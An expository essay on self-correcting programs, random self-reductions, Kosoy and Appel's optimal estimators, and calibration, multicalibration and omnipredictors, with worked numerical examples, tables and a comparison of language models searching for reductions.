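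An error rate of 20% is worse than the 10% we started with, but repetition lowers it. Suppose the self-corrector makes 25 independent trials, each with a new r, and outputs the most common result. The output can be wrong only if 13 or more trials fail. If each trial has a 20% chance of failing, the chance of that is about 0.037%. The table gives the same calculation for other programs.

| Program wrong on | Failure per trial, at most | Failure of a vote over 25 trials, at most |
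|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs | 10% | 1 in 6 million |
| 10% of inputs | 20% | 1 in 2,700 |
| 20% of inputs | 40% | 15% |
| 25% of inputs | 50% | 50% |

The vote guarantees an improvement only if the program is already fairly good. A self-tester checks whether it is good enough. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that both the tester and the corrector are efficient and can be made as reliable as the user likes.

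The technique has been used in computer security. An attacker with physical access to a chip can induce errors, for instance with a voltage glitch, and sometimes recover a secret key from the faulty output. In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) replaced operations such as modular exponentiation with randomised versions and took a majority vote. They used this to protect RSA signatures and key generation in Kyber, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Because the chip works on random numbers instead of the secret ones, its power consumption leaked two orders of magnitude less about the secret.

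### Polynomials and the permanent

The same idea works for polynomials. Redlich and Saraf, in notes on a lecture by Madhu Sudan, credit this extension to Beaver and Feigenbaum and to Lipton. Lipton's best-known application is the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every minus sign becomes a plus. The matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

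Suppose we want the permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix M modulo 11 and have a program that computes most such permanents correctly. We pick a random matrix X, say the one with rows (1, 0) and (2, 5), and run the program on M + X, M + 2X and M + 3X. Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own. The correct answers are 6, 1 and 6. The permanent of M + tX is a polynomial of degree two in t, so three values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of M. The interpolation formula gives 3 × 6 − 3 × 1 + 6 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11.

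An n × n matrix needs n + 1 calls. If the program is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices, all the calls return correct answers with probability at least two thirds, and a vote over repeated runs can raise that probability. Larger matrices require greater accuracy. The program may be wrong on 11% of 2 × 2 matrices but only 0.33% of 100 × 100 matrices.

The result matters because computing the permanent is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of yes/no problems whose yes answers all have proofs that a computer can check quickly. If no fast algorithm computes all permanents, then none computes nearly all of them either. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and, less than four hours later, OpenAI published computer-checked proofs of one form of this hardness. The proofs show that, in ordinary arithmetic, no method that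 uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with n.

### Finding the reductions automatically

A self-corrector needs a formula such as f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), and for four decades experts derived these formulas by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues automated the search with a tool called Bitween (*Learning Randomized Reductions*, 2026). Given a program for f, Bitween runs it at x, r, x + r, x − r and x × r for random values of x and r, then multiplies the outputs together in every combination up to degree two or three. It uses linear regression to look for a weighted sum of these products that matches the target value on all the samples. After each round, it drops the terms with small weights and refits the rest. When the set of terms stops changing, it rounds the weights to simple fractions, and a computer algebra system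 checks whether the formula holds exactly.

One of its discoveries concerns the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is common in neural networks. From 15 random samples, Bitween found the first known randomized self-reduction for it:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

We can check it at x = ln 3 and r = ln 2, where σ(r) is 2/3 and σ(x + r) is 6/7. The numerator is −2/7 and the denominator is −8/21, so the ratio is 3/4, which equals σ(ln 3).

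Erata and colleagues tested the approach on 80 functions from science and machine learning. The regression version found at least one reduction for 43 of them (54%), taking about five seconds per function on average. Three other search methods, including genetic programming, did so for 32% to 51%. In a second version, a language model proposes new points at which to evaluate f, such as √(x² + y²), and can call both the regression and the algebra system as tools. The next table compares this version with the same models without those tools. An unverified formula is one the models returned that failed the automatic check.

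| Model | Functions solved without the tools | Functions solved with the tools | Unverified formulas without | Unverified formulas with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 59% | 112 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 66% | 153 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64% | 80% | 172 | 26 |

Claude Opus 4.1 with the tools did best, solving 64 of 80 functions. The weakest of the three models solved slightly fewer functions with the tools than without, and it also called them least often. All three models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The team then tried 17 functions on other mathematical objects, such as matrices and quaternions. Claude Opus 4.1 with the tools found reductions for all 17, while regression alone found them for 11. A reduction may still exist when the search finds nothing, since f can be evaluated at infinitely many points.

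I would not read the 80% as the share of functions for which we now have a self-corrector.

The algebra system confirms that a formula is an exact identity, but the guarantee also requires each query to be uniformly random, and the real numbers have no uniform distribution. The experiments drew numbers between −10 and 10. For x = 10 and r from that range, x + r lies between 0 and 20, so about half the queries are above 10, where nobody has measured the program's error rate. Arithmetic modulo a prime avoids this problem because the numbers wrap around.

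### Why NP-complete problems resist the method

The teacher from the first section might ask whether three groups are enough to keep all friends apart. Unlike the two-group version, this question is NP-complete, so every problem in NP reduces to it. A self-corrector for it would turn any program that handles typical friendship lists into one that handles all of them. There is good evidence that no self-corrector of the simplest kind exists.

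Feigenbaum and Fortnow studied non-adaptive random self-reductions, in which every question is fixed before any answer is received. If an NP-complete problem had one, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems, each containing the ones before it, that starts with P (the problems that a computer can solve quickly) and NP. The collapse would make all the classes from the third level upwards equal. Most complexity theorists consider that unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. Ruling it out would also settle whether P equals NP, which 新智元 describes as still open after the November proofs.

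*Average-Case Complexity* presents their argument, which uses a self-reduction to prove "no" answers. A "yes" answer to the teacher's question is easy to prove, because anyone can check a proposed grouping, but nobody knows a short proof for "no" answers that works in general. Suppose that a non-adaptive random self-reduction exists, and that an all-knowing prover wants to convince a sceptic that three groups are not enough for a certain list.

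1. The sceptic runs the self-reduction many times and sends the prover all the random lists that it generates.
2. The prover labels each list yes or no and supplies a grouping for every yes. The prover therefore cannot fake a yes, but can falsely label a list no.
3. The sceptic knows what share of random lists of this length deserve a yes, and rejects the proof if noticeably fewer have one.
4. Otherwise the sceptic accepts if every run of the self-reduction, using the prover's labels, outputs no.

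To mislead the sceptic, the prover would have to lie at least once in every run, and that many lies would make the number of yeses too low. The only outside information the sceptic needs is the share of yeses for each length. If every no had a proof of this kind, the collapse would follow.

The argument needs the random lists to have the same distribution whatever the original list was. Bogdanov and Trevisan removed that restriction in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*. They showed that a non-adaptive self-corrector for an NP-complete problem would collapse the hierarchy to the third level even if its questions depend on the input. This holds for any distribution from which a fast program can sample. Holenstein and Künzler (2013) simplified parts of the proof in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*. They note that it does not rule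 out reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or that read the predictor's code instead of only running it.

Worst-case to average-case reductions exist for several problems that are probably not NP-complete. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists the permanent, the discrete logarithm, quadratic residuosity and certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In 1996 Ajtai showed that an algorithm for random instances of one lattice problem would approximate the shortest vector in every lattice, and cryptographers have since built many schemes on results of this type. However, the lattice problems that these reductions start from are unlikely to be NP-hard, because their yes and no answers both have short proofs. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's argument requires that every yes answer can be checked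 quickly, so it does not apply to the permanent.

It is not known whether all of NP would be easy in the worst case if it were easy on average. In the best partial result, Hirahara (2021) proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then each has an algorithm that solves every instance of length n in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which is only somewhat faster than exhaustive search. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that improving this result to fast algorithms is equivalent to finding a certain reduction between two problems about the shortest fast program that outputs a given string. They also proved that no argument can supply this reduction if the argument would work equally well for computers with access to an arbitrary black box, which rules out many standard techniques.

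### Voting over paraphrases

The proof for self-correction does not cover the similar method of asking a language model one question in 25 wordings and taking the majority answer. Instead of relying on the program's answer for 20, the self-corrector runs the program on other numbers, such as 78 and 58. Each of these is uniformly random, so the program's overall error rate limits how often it fails on them. But every paraphrase of the teacher's question is about the same friendship list. If that list is hard for the model, it will probably be hard in most wordings, so the errors are correlated.

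Three imaginary models each answer yes/no questions and are wrong 10% of the time, averaged over all questions and wordings.

- The first is wrong on a random 10% of the wordings of every question, independently each time. A vote over 25 wordings fails about once in 6 million questions.
- The second is wrong on every wording of 10% of the questions and right on the rest. Voting changes nothing, and the error rate stays at 10%.
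- The third is wrong on a random 60% of the wordings of one question in six, and right on all others. For those hard questions the vote is wrong 85% of the time, so voting raises the overall error rate from 10% to 14%.

A developer who wants a self-corrector's guarantee for a language model has to change the question the model is asked. To multiply x by 7 modulo 101, for example, the developer repeatedly picks a new random r, asks the model about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first, then takes a vote among the results. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, and it requires the model to be wrong on fewer than a quarter of the numbers from 0 to 100.

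## Does the best feasible estimator stay best after a reduction?

The first section mentioned a number plate, 7614829, with about a 22% chance of being prime. Kosoy gets that figure by mental arithmetic. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, which gives a probability of about 0.06 here. The number is odd, which doubles the probability, because half of all numbers are even and practically none of those are prime. It is also not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 3/2 and 5/4, and 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 is about 0.22. Someone with more time could also try 7, 11, 13 and so on. Each prime that fails to divide the number raises the probability, which reaches a little over 60% after 269. The next prime, 271, divides the number, so the probability drops to zero.

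An estimated 22% chance that a number is prime is not very informative when the number is composite, but it may be the best estimate anyone can make in a few seconds. Unlike an error rate or a calibration result, the claim that an estimate is the best feasible one compares the predictor with every other predictor that has the same resources. The exact-transfer identity does not cover this comparison, because a reduction can preserve the predictor's score exactly even when other predictors have an advantage on the original task that they lack on the translated one.

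### What makes an estimator optimal

*New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Kosoy's theory as a framework for logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out. Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the final version in 2020.

A distributional estimation problem, in their terms, consists of a distribution over questions for each size k and a function f that gives the correct answer to each question. Answers can be any numbers within fixed limits, and for yes/no questions they are 1 and 0. An estimator P is a program whose running time grows at most polynomially with k. It is optimal if every other such program Q satisfies

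E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

where x is a random question of size k. The allowance ε(k) must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. The definition needs some allowance because a rival can always memorise the answers to finitely many questions.

For yes/no questions, the two averages are Brier scores. An optimal estimator therefore has negligible regret relative to polynomial-time programs, but not necessarily relative to all predictors.

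Kosoy and Appel point out that the number plate example does not quite fit the definition. A polynomial-time program can test whether a number is prime, so for large numbers the optimal estimator outputs 0 or 1. Intermediate probabilities would be optimal only among programs with tighter limits on their resources.

Optimal estimators are calibrated. If an optimal estimator P gives estimates between a and b on a share α of the questions, the average correct answer to those questions lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α), where ε is again a small allowance. Suppose P's estimates in that interval were too high by 0.1 on average. A rival could copy P but subtract 0.1 from those estimates, which would lower the Brier score by α × 0.01. Because P is optimal, no such rival can lower the score by more than ε. If ε is 0.0001, the estimates can be off by up to 0.02 on average in an interval containing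 a quarter of the questions, and by up to 0.1 in one containing 1% of them.

The rival must be given the amount to subtract, so the theorem allows programs to use advice, a short string that may depend on k but not on the question.

A similar argument covers other patterns in the errors. If a fast program that sees the question and the estimate could output a number that correlates noticeably with the error, a rival estimator could use that number to correct the estimate and reduce the error. Estimators whose errors contain no such pattern are also close to unique, since any two for the same task have a negligible mean squared difference.

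### A reduction that preserves the score and loses optimality

Kosoy and Appel give an example in which both conditions of the exact-transfer identity hold, but the best estimator for B becomes a bad one for A. It relies on a one-way function f, which is quick to compute but no fast program can invert with more than a negligible chance of success. The function must also be one-to-one, meaning that no two inputs have the same output.

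1. A question of task A consists of two random strings of k bits, x and y. The answer is their inner product modulo 2, which is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For x = 1011 and y = 0110, only the third position counts, so the answer is 1.
2. The reduction replaces x with f(x) and leaves y as it is. Task B consists of the pairs (f(x), y), with the frequencies that the translation produces.
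3. The correct answer to (f(x), y) is still the inner product of x and y. This makes sense as a definition because only one x produces f(x).
4. On B, always outputting 1/2 is optimal. By a theorem of Goldreich and Levin, any fast program that predicted the inner product from f(x) and y noticeably better than a coin flip would yield a fast program that inverts f.
5. The translated predictor for A also outputs 1/2 every time, and its Brier score is 0.25. But a program that reads x and y directly can simply compute the inner product, and it scores 0.

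| | Task A: x and y visible | Task B: f(x) and y visible |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of always outputting 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best score for a fast program | 0 | 0.25, less a negligible amount |
| Best score with unlimited time | 0 | 0 |

The translated predictor keeps its score, and it stays calibrated because almost exactly half the answers are 1. But its regret against fast programs rises from almost zero to 0.25.

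The guarantees in the second section avoid this problem because they are about regret relative to all predictors, including ones with unlimited time. The last row of the table shows that the constant 1/2 has a regret of 0.25 on both tasks by this measure. Its regret differs between the tasks only when the comparison is with fast programs.

A predictor's regret on A cannot exceed its loss on A, which equals its loss on B. A predictor that is nearly perfect on B is therefore nearly perfect on A, and no predictor can beat it by much there. So complexity theorists who look for algorithms that are right on almost every question need no extra condition. The condition matters only for tasks on which even the best fast program has a substantial loss.

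In the usual sense, the translation loses no information, because anyone with unlimited time could recover x from f(x). *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) uses nearly the same construction to separate information from usable information. Its x has n bits, and f(x) carries all n, but no fast program that sees only f(x) can predict a random inner product with noticeable success. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes how a deterministic function can make data appear to contain much more information to an observer with limited time. The increase is limited if a short program can invert the function efficiently, a condition similar to Kosoy and Appel's remedy.

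### Resampling the original question

To preserve optimality, Kosoy and Appel require the reduction to be pseudo-invertible. In the simplest version, there are three conditions.

1. Distribution: the translated questions have B's distribution, up to a negligible total variation distance.
2. Answers: the correct answer to a question and the correct answer to its translation differ by a negligible amount on average.
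3. Resampling: given a translated question, a fast program can output a random question of A that might have produced it, with approximately the right frequencies.

The conditions on distribution and answers are approximate versions of those in the exact-transfer identity. The resampling condition is new, and the counterexample violates it. Only one x maps to f(x), so a program that resampled x would have to invert f.

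A resampler does not have to recover the original question. When the teacher's friendship list becomes a graph, the students' names disappear, and nobody can work them out from the nodes and edges. But if the names have nothing to do with who is friends with whom, a program can assign names from the class register to the nodes at random, and the resulting list is as typical as the original. If siblings were often friends and shared a surname, the program would have to take the friendships into account when assigning names, which could take much longer.

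Resampling is always possible with unlimited time, so the condition is about speed. *Computationally efficient reductions between some statistical models* (2024) gives a similar example from statistics. Data from one model can be converted into data that closely resemble another's, but no polynomial-time program can do this if standard conjectures hold.

The proof that these conditions preserve optimality converts any predictor that beats the translated one on A into a predictor that beats the original on B. Suppose P is optimal on B with a Brier score of 0.20, so the translated predictor also scores 0.20 on A. If some fast program Q scored 0.15 on A, it could be converted into a predictor that beats P on B, contradicting P's optimality.

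1. Build a new predictor for B. Given a question y, it uses the resampler to draw a question x′ of A that translates to y, and outputs Q(x′).
2. If y is a random question of B, then x′ is a random question of A, so Q is working on the questions on which it scores 0.15.
3. The correct answers to x′ and y are the same, so the new predictor scores 0.15 on B.
4. The resampler and Q are both fast, so the new predictor is fast too. It beats P on B, which contradicts the optimality of P.

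The theorem is asymptotic, but the same proof steps give a bound for a single distribution of yes/no questions. Let r be P's regret on B, t the total variation distance between the translated questions and B's own, and d the share of questions whose correct answer changes in translation. Let s be the resampler's average error, also in total variation distance. The translated predictor's regret on A is at most r + s + 2t + 2d. The terms t and d are doubled because each can both raise P's loss and lower the loss of the predictor it is compared with. If r is 0.02 and the other three are 0.01 each, the regret on A is at most 0.07.

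The set of rivals also changes, because the new predictor must run both the resampler and Q. Suppose P is the best program for B that runs within one second, and resampling takes 0.4 seconds. The bound then covers only rivals on A that run within 0.6 seconds. This doesn't affect the asymptotic theorem, because a polynomial-time program and a polynomial-time resampler together still run in polynomial time.

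Ordinary reductions are enough to prove that a task is hard, as with RSA, and *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) describes the same use in statistics. But the target task may be much harder than the original, as in the one-way function example. Optimality carries over only if the target is not harder in the relevant sense. The resampler ensures this by letting rival estimators for A be used on B.

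### Random translations and changed distributions

Some reductions make random choices and preserve the answer only on average. Suppose the teacher asks what share of all possible splits into two groups keeps friends apart. For the friendships 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, 2 of the 16 ways of assigning four students to two groups do so, so the answer is 0.125. A reduction could pick a split at random and ask whether it keeps friends apart. The answer to this new question is always 0 or 1, but its average over the random splits is 0.125.

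The translated predictor in Kosoy and Appel's theorem runs the randomized reduction many times and averages the estimates. If the answers lie between 0 and 1, the random choices add an average error of at most 1/√γ after γ runs, which is 0.1 for 100 runs and 0.01 for 10,000. A polynomial number of runs cannot make this error negligible in the strict sense, so the theorem works only with a weaker standard, such as an error of at most 1/k. The forum post *stability of optimal predictor schemes under a broader class of reductions* introduces the same kind of reduction and allows individual answers to vary widely around the correct average.

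The theory also allows the translated questions to have a different distribution from B's, but Levin's domination condition is too weak to preserve optimality. If we keep only the questions in task B from the one-way function example whose answer is 1, each becomes only about twice as common, because they make up almost exactly half of B. An error rate can therefore at most roughly double. But the constant 1/2, which was optimal on B, is no longer optimal, because it still scores 0.25 while a program that always outputs 1 now scores 0.

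Kosoy and Appel therefore also require, as part of domination, that a fast program can compute how much more common each question has become. In the example, that would mean computing the answers. If such a program exists, a competing estimator on B can use Q for the questions that have become more common and copy P on the others. Suppose the translated questions spread evenly over 5% of B and a fast program can recognise them. If Q beat P by 0.1 on those questions, the combined estimator would beat P by 0.005 on all of B. The regret can therefore grow by a factor of at most 20 in this case.

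With this change, the reductions are flexible enough to allow complete problems, single tasks to which every task in a large class reduces. The construction adapts the standard one for NP. A question of the complete problem contains a program b that checks proofs, a time limit, a program a that generates questions, and a string x that a has generated. The answer is yes if b accepts x together with some proof of limited length. To translate a question x from a particular task, the reduction attaches that task's two programs, pads them with random bits, and fills in the time limit. Resampling is trivial because x is part of the translated question. Under some technical conditions, an optimal estimator for the complete problem would yield one for every NP task whose questions a fast program can generate.

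However, the regret may grow enormously in the reduction. In the complete problem, the bits that encode the two programs are random. If a task's programs are only 20 bits long each, the translated questions make up about one in 2⁴⁰ of the complete problem's questions, so the regret could grow by a factor of about a trillion. The asymptotic theorem still holds because this factor does not depend on k.

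### How usable the theory is

An optimality result requires a proof that no fast program does better, and such proofs are rare. Even the one-way function example assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reports that it has become popular to prove statistical problems hard by assuming that another problem, usually planted clique, is hard. The planted clique problem is to detect a hidden group of nodes, all joined to one another, in an otherwise random graph. Optimality results for realistic tasks will probably also depend on unproved assumptions like these.

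It is easier to show that an optimal estimator exists. Kosoy and Appel prove that every distributional estimation problem has an estimator that is optimal in a weaker sense, if programs may use advice whose length grows logarithmically. The advice is the best short program for each size and time limit, and finding it may be impossible in practice. Their second existence theorem is closer to machine learning. It applies when a fast program can generate questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers, much as an examiner can write a problem by starting from its solution. The estimator generates a batch of solved questions, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error.

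The weaker sense of optimality is very weak, though, because it allows the excess error to shrink as slowly as one over the logarithm of the running time. If the excess is 0.1 after a thousand steps, it may not fall to 0.05 until a million steps.

Some tasks have no optimal estimator that works without advice. Suppose that all questions of the same size have the same answer, but no fast program can compute it. An estimator with one bit of advice for each size would get every question right. Kosoy and Appel show that an optimal estimator without advice must do as well as any estimator with a fixed number of advice bits. Such an estimator would therefore have to be almost perfect on this task, which contradicts the assumption that no fast program can compute the answer.

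The theory also leaves out many of the reductions in the previous two sections. It covers only reductions that translate a question into one other question and use the answer unchanged, apart from averaging over random translations. This excludes error-correcting tournaments, which choose later questions based on earlier answers, and self-correctors, which combine several answers by a formula. Kosoy and Appel call reductions with several adaptive queries interesting but do not study them.

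Kosoy and Appel also left out their results on systems of programs that predict one another, a subject that the forum post *reflection with optimal predictors* discusses. Others later took up related ideas. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes heuristic estimators, which are efficient programs that estimate the probability of a mathematical statement from a set of informal arguments about it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that such an estimator should not be able to easily predict its own errors, which is close to the condition on error patterns above. But a heuristic estimator works on a single statement and needs no distribution over questions, so the theorems about reductions do not apply to it directly.

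Resampling is useful even when nobody can prove that a predictor is optimal. If B has an answer key and A does not, an evaluator can use the resampler to turn a question of B, with its answer, into a question of A. Under the three conditions, the answer is still correct and the new questions have A's distribution, apart from small errors. The evaluator can then grade any predictor on A, including a language model that gets the teacher's question directly. The resampler can be hard to build, though. A program can easily put names on the nodes of a graph, but the ways real teachers phrase their requests are much harder to reproduce with the right frequencies.

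## When does calibration support new questions, groups and decisions?

Hardly anyone can prove that a real predictor is the best feasible one. Calibration is easier to achieve, and it gives a guarantee to people whose decisions the developer knew nothing about. Calibration alone gives only a narrow guarantee, but since 2021 researchers have found ways to extend it to many losses, groups and rival predictors at once.

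### What plain calibration guarantees

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day gives a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a rainy day gives a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so it is worth carrying whenever p is at least 0.1.

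Suppose the forecaster is calibrated but far from perfect. Of the days with a forecast of 0.3, 30% are rainy, so on those days the average loss is 0.07 for carrying an umbrella and 0.27 for leaving it at home. Anyone who treated 0.3 as the true chance of rain would calculate the same two numbers. This holds for every forecast value and every set of losses, so it also covers a user deciding whether to move a party indoors. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the two resulting guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". The user's average loss is what the forecasts implied, and no other way of turning forecasts into actions would have lowered it. Conversely, if a predictor is miscalibrated, some user could do better by systematically altering its outputs.

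The guarantee covers only users whose only information is the forecast. Even a forecaster that always predicts the overall share of rainy days meets this guarantee, but someone who also looks at the sky can often do better.

### Groups with opposite errors

Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.3 chance of having a certain illness, and 300 of them have it, so the predictor is calibrated. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 1, and leaving an ill one untreated carries a loss of 4. Treatment is therefore worthwhile at a risk of 0.2 or more, and a doctor who trusts the predictor treats everyone. The (invented) figures for two age groups differ from the overall figures.

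| Patients | Number | Share ill | Average cost if all are treated | Average cost if none are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 500 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 60 and over | 500 | 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Across all patients, the average loss from treatment is 0.7, as the prediction implied. But a clinic that sees only patients under 60 would have a lower average loss if it treated nobody.

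Levin's domination condition limits how far an error rate can rise when the distribution changes, but it doesn't limit the calibration error here. Patients under 60 make up half of the total, so looking only at them could at most double an error rate, yet the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.2. The predictor overestimates the risk by 0.2 in one group and underestimates it by 0.2 in the other, and these errors cancel only when the groups are mixed in the original proportions.

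### Why calibrated probabilities do not multiply

We also can't infer much about the combination of two questions from calibration on each one. Suppose a predictor gives P and Q each a probability of 0.5 in a large number of cases, and each turns out true half the time. The frequency of "P and Q" could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so multiplying the two probabilities to get 0.25 may give the wrong answer.

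| Relation between P and Q | Frequency of "P and Q" | Brier score of always outputting 0.25 | Brier score of the best constant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never both true | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Always both true or both false | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

In general, if P has probability p and Q has probability q, the probability of both lies between p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q.

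Multiplying the probabilities of P and Q can give the wrong probability for "P and Q" even if neither directly influences the other. Suppose P and Q each have a 0.8 chance of being true in half the cases and a 0.2 chance in the other half, and are independent within each half. Always outputting 0.5 is still calibrated for both, but "P and Q" is true in (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 34% of cases, while multiplying gives 25%. A predictor that distinguished the two halves could get the right answer by multiplying its probabilities.

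The probabilities of P and of Q do not determine the probability of "P and Q". Definite answers avoid this problem, because the correct answer to "P and Q" follows from the correct answers to P and to Q. A system that asks both questions and combines the answers therefore has an error rate no higher than the sum of its error rates on the two questions.

One remedy is to treat the pair as a single outcome with four possible values. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, define calibration for outcomes with any finite number of values. Leaving aside smaller factors, the number of samples their algorithm needs for a strong form of calibration grows as (1/ε)^ℓ for ℓ values and an error of ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is 10,000 for two statements (four values) and 100 million for three (eight values). If only one combination matters, such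 as "P and Q", calibrating the predictor on that combination as a yes/no question takes far fewer samples.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced two conditions in 2018 as standards of fairness to deal with the problem of groups. Both refer to a collection of groups, possibly overlapping, that the developer chooses in advance.

- A predictor is multiaccurate if, within each group, the average prediction equals the share of outcomes that are yes.
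- It is multicalibrated if, within each group, a fraction p of the questions with prediction p turn out true.

*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) writes multiaccuracy as E[g(X)(Y − p(X))] = 0 for every g in the collection. Multicalibration requires the same equation to hold when the average is taken separately for each value of p(X). To represent a group, g(X) equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, but g can also be a numerical weight, such as a patient's age.

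Multiaccuracy alone is a weak guarantee. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two people each toss a fair coin, and a predictor gives one a probability of heads of 0 and the other a probability of 1. The average prediction is correct, but both predictions are badly wrong.

A predictor can be multiaccurate and calibrated overall without being multicalibrated. The next table shows the share of yes outcomes for each combination of two groups and two prediction values. All four combinations are equally common.

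| | Share of yes at prediction 0.4 | Share of yes at prediction 0.6 | Average prediction | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both groups | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The predictions in the bottom row are calibrated overall, and their average is right in each group. But in group A they contain no information, and in group B they are too close to 0.5.

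### One predictor for many losses

Users with different losses may need quite different rules. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give an example in which each question has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the chance of a yes is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the user should act when x₁ is greater than x₂. The umbrella owner, who acts at a probability of 0.1, should act when x₁ is greater than a ninth of x₂. The boundaries are different lines, and finding one does not help find the other. A developer could train a separate rule for each user, but would need to know every user's loss in advance.

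An omnipredictor avoids this problem. It is a single predictor whose outputs each user can convert into actions that do nearly as well, on that user's own loss, as the best rule in a comparison class C. Gopalan and colleagues proved that any predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to C is an omnipredictor.

- Losses: the loss must be convex in the action, which means that an average of two actions costs no more than the average of their costs. It must also not be too steep, so that a small change in the action changes the loss by at most B times as much. Squared error, logistic loss and absolute error with different costs for the two kinds of mistake all qualify.
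- Comparison class: C can be any collection of rules fixed in advance, for example small decision trees. The guarantee extends to weighted sums of these rules, but the error grows in proportion to the total weight.
- Post-processing: the user treats the prediction as the true probability and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. For squared error, this action is the prediction itself. For absolute error, it is 1 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No further data are necessary.

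Multicalibration here means that, among questions with the same prediction, the output of each rule in C has almost no covariance with the outcome. If the absolute covariance is at most α on average, the user's loss exceeds that of the best rule in C by at most 2αB, which is 0.01 when α = 0.005 and B = 1. The bound has a small extra term for losses that are steep outside a limited range of actions, such as the exponential loss.

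The proof covers one prediction value at a time. For example, on the questions with a prediction of 0.3, a rival rule might output 0.2 for half and 0.6 for the other half, with no correlation to the outcome. Its average squared error would be 0.26.

1. Replace the rival's outputs on the questions whose answer is yes with their average, and do the same for those whose answer is no. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise it.
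2. Multicalibration ensures that these two averages are almost equal. Here both are 0.4, so the rival might as well output 0.4 every time, for a loss of 0.22.
3. The rival now takes the same action on every question, and 30% of the answers are yes. The best single action is the one that a user takes by trusting the prediction of 0.3, and its loss is 0.21.

The argument resembles the one for Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators, whose errors contain no pattern that a fast program could exploit. Multicalibration excludes only patterns that the rules in C can detect. This makes it much easier to achieve, because a training algorithm needs only a method for finding a rule slightly better than guessing whenever C contains a good one.

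The theorem's conclusion can fail just outside its conditions. Gopalan and colleagues take three random bits as the question and let the answer be yes if the number of 1s is even. C consists of all weighted sums of the bits plus a constant. Each bit by itself is uncorrelated with the answer, so always outputting 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for C, and a user of this predictor is wrong half the time. But the rule "yes if at least two bits are 1" is wrong only when all three bits are equal, which happens a quarter of the time. This rule only compares a sum in C with a threshold, but that puts it outside C.

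Comparing the predictor with every possible rule would avoid such gaps, but it can require too much data. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that the largest excess loss of any user, compared with knowing the true probabilities, is at most twice the predictor's mean absolute distance from those probabilities and at least the square of that distance divided by 210. Keeping the excess loss near zero for every user therefore requires learning the true probabilities closely. With ten numerical features and no strong assumptions, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data.

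### Why calibrated multiaccuracy can suffice

Full multicalibration is often unnecessary. Dwork and colleagues give a short proof of a result from *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), which needs only calibration and a form of multiaccuracy. It works for any loss with values between 0 and 1, convex or not.

1. Replace each real outcome with a simulated one that is yes with the predicted probability. If the predictor is calibrated, the pair (prediction, outcome) keeps its distribution, so the user's average loss does not change.
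2. In the simulation, the predictions are the true probabilities. A user who trusts them does at least as well as any rival.
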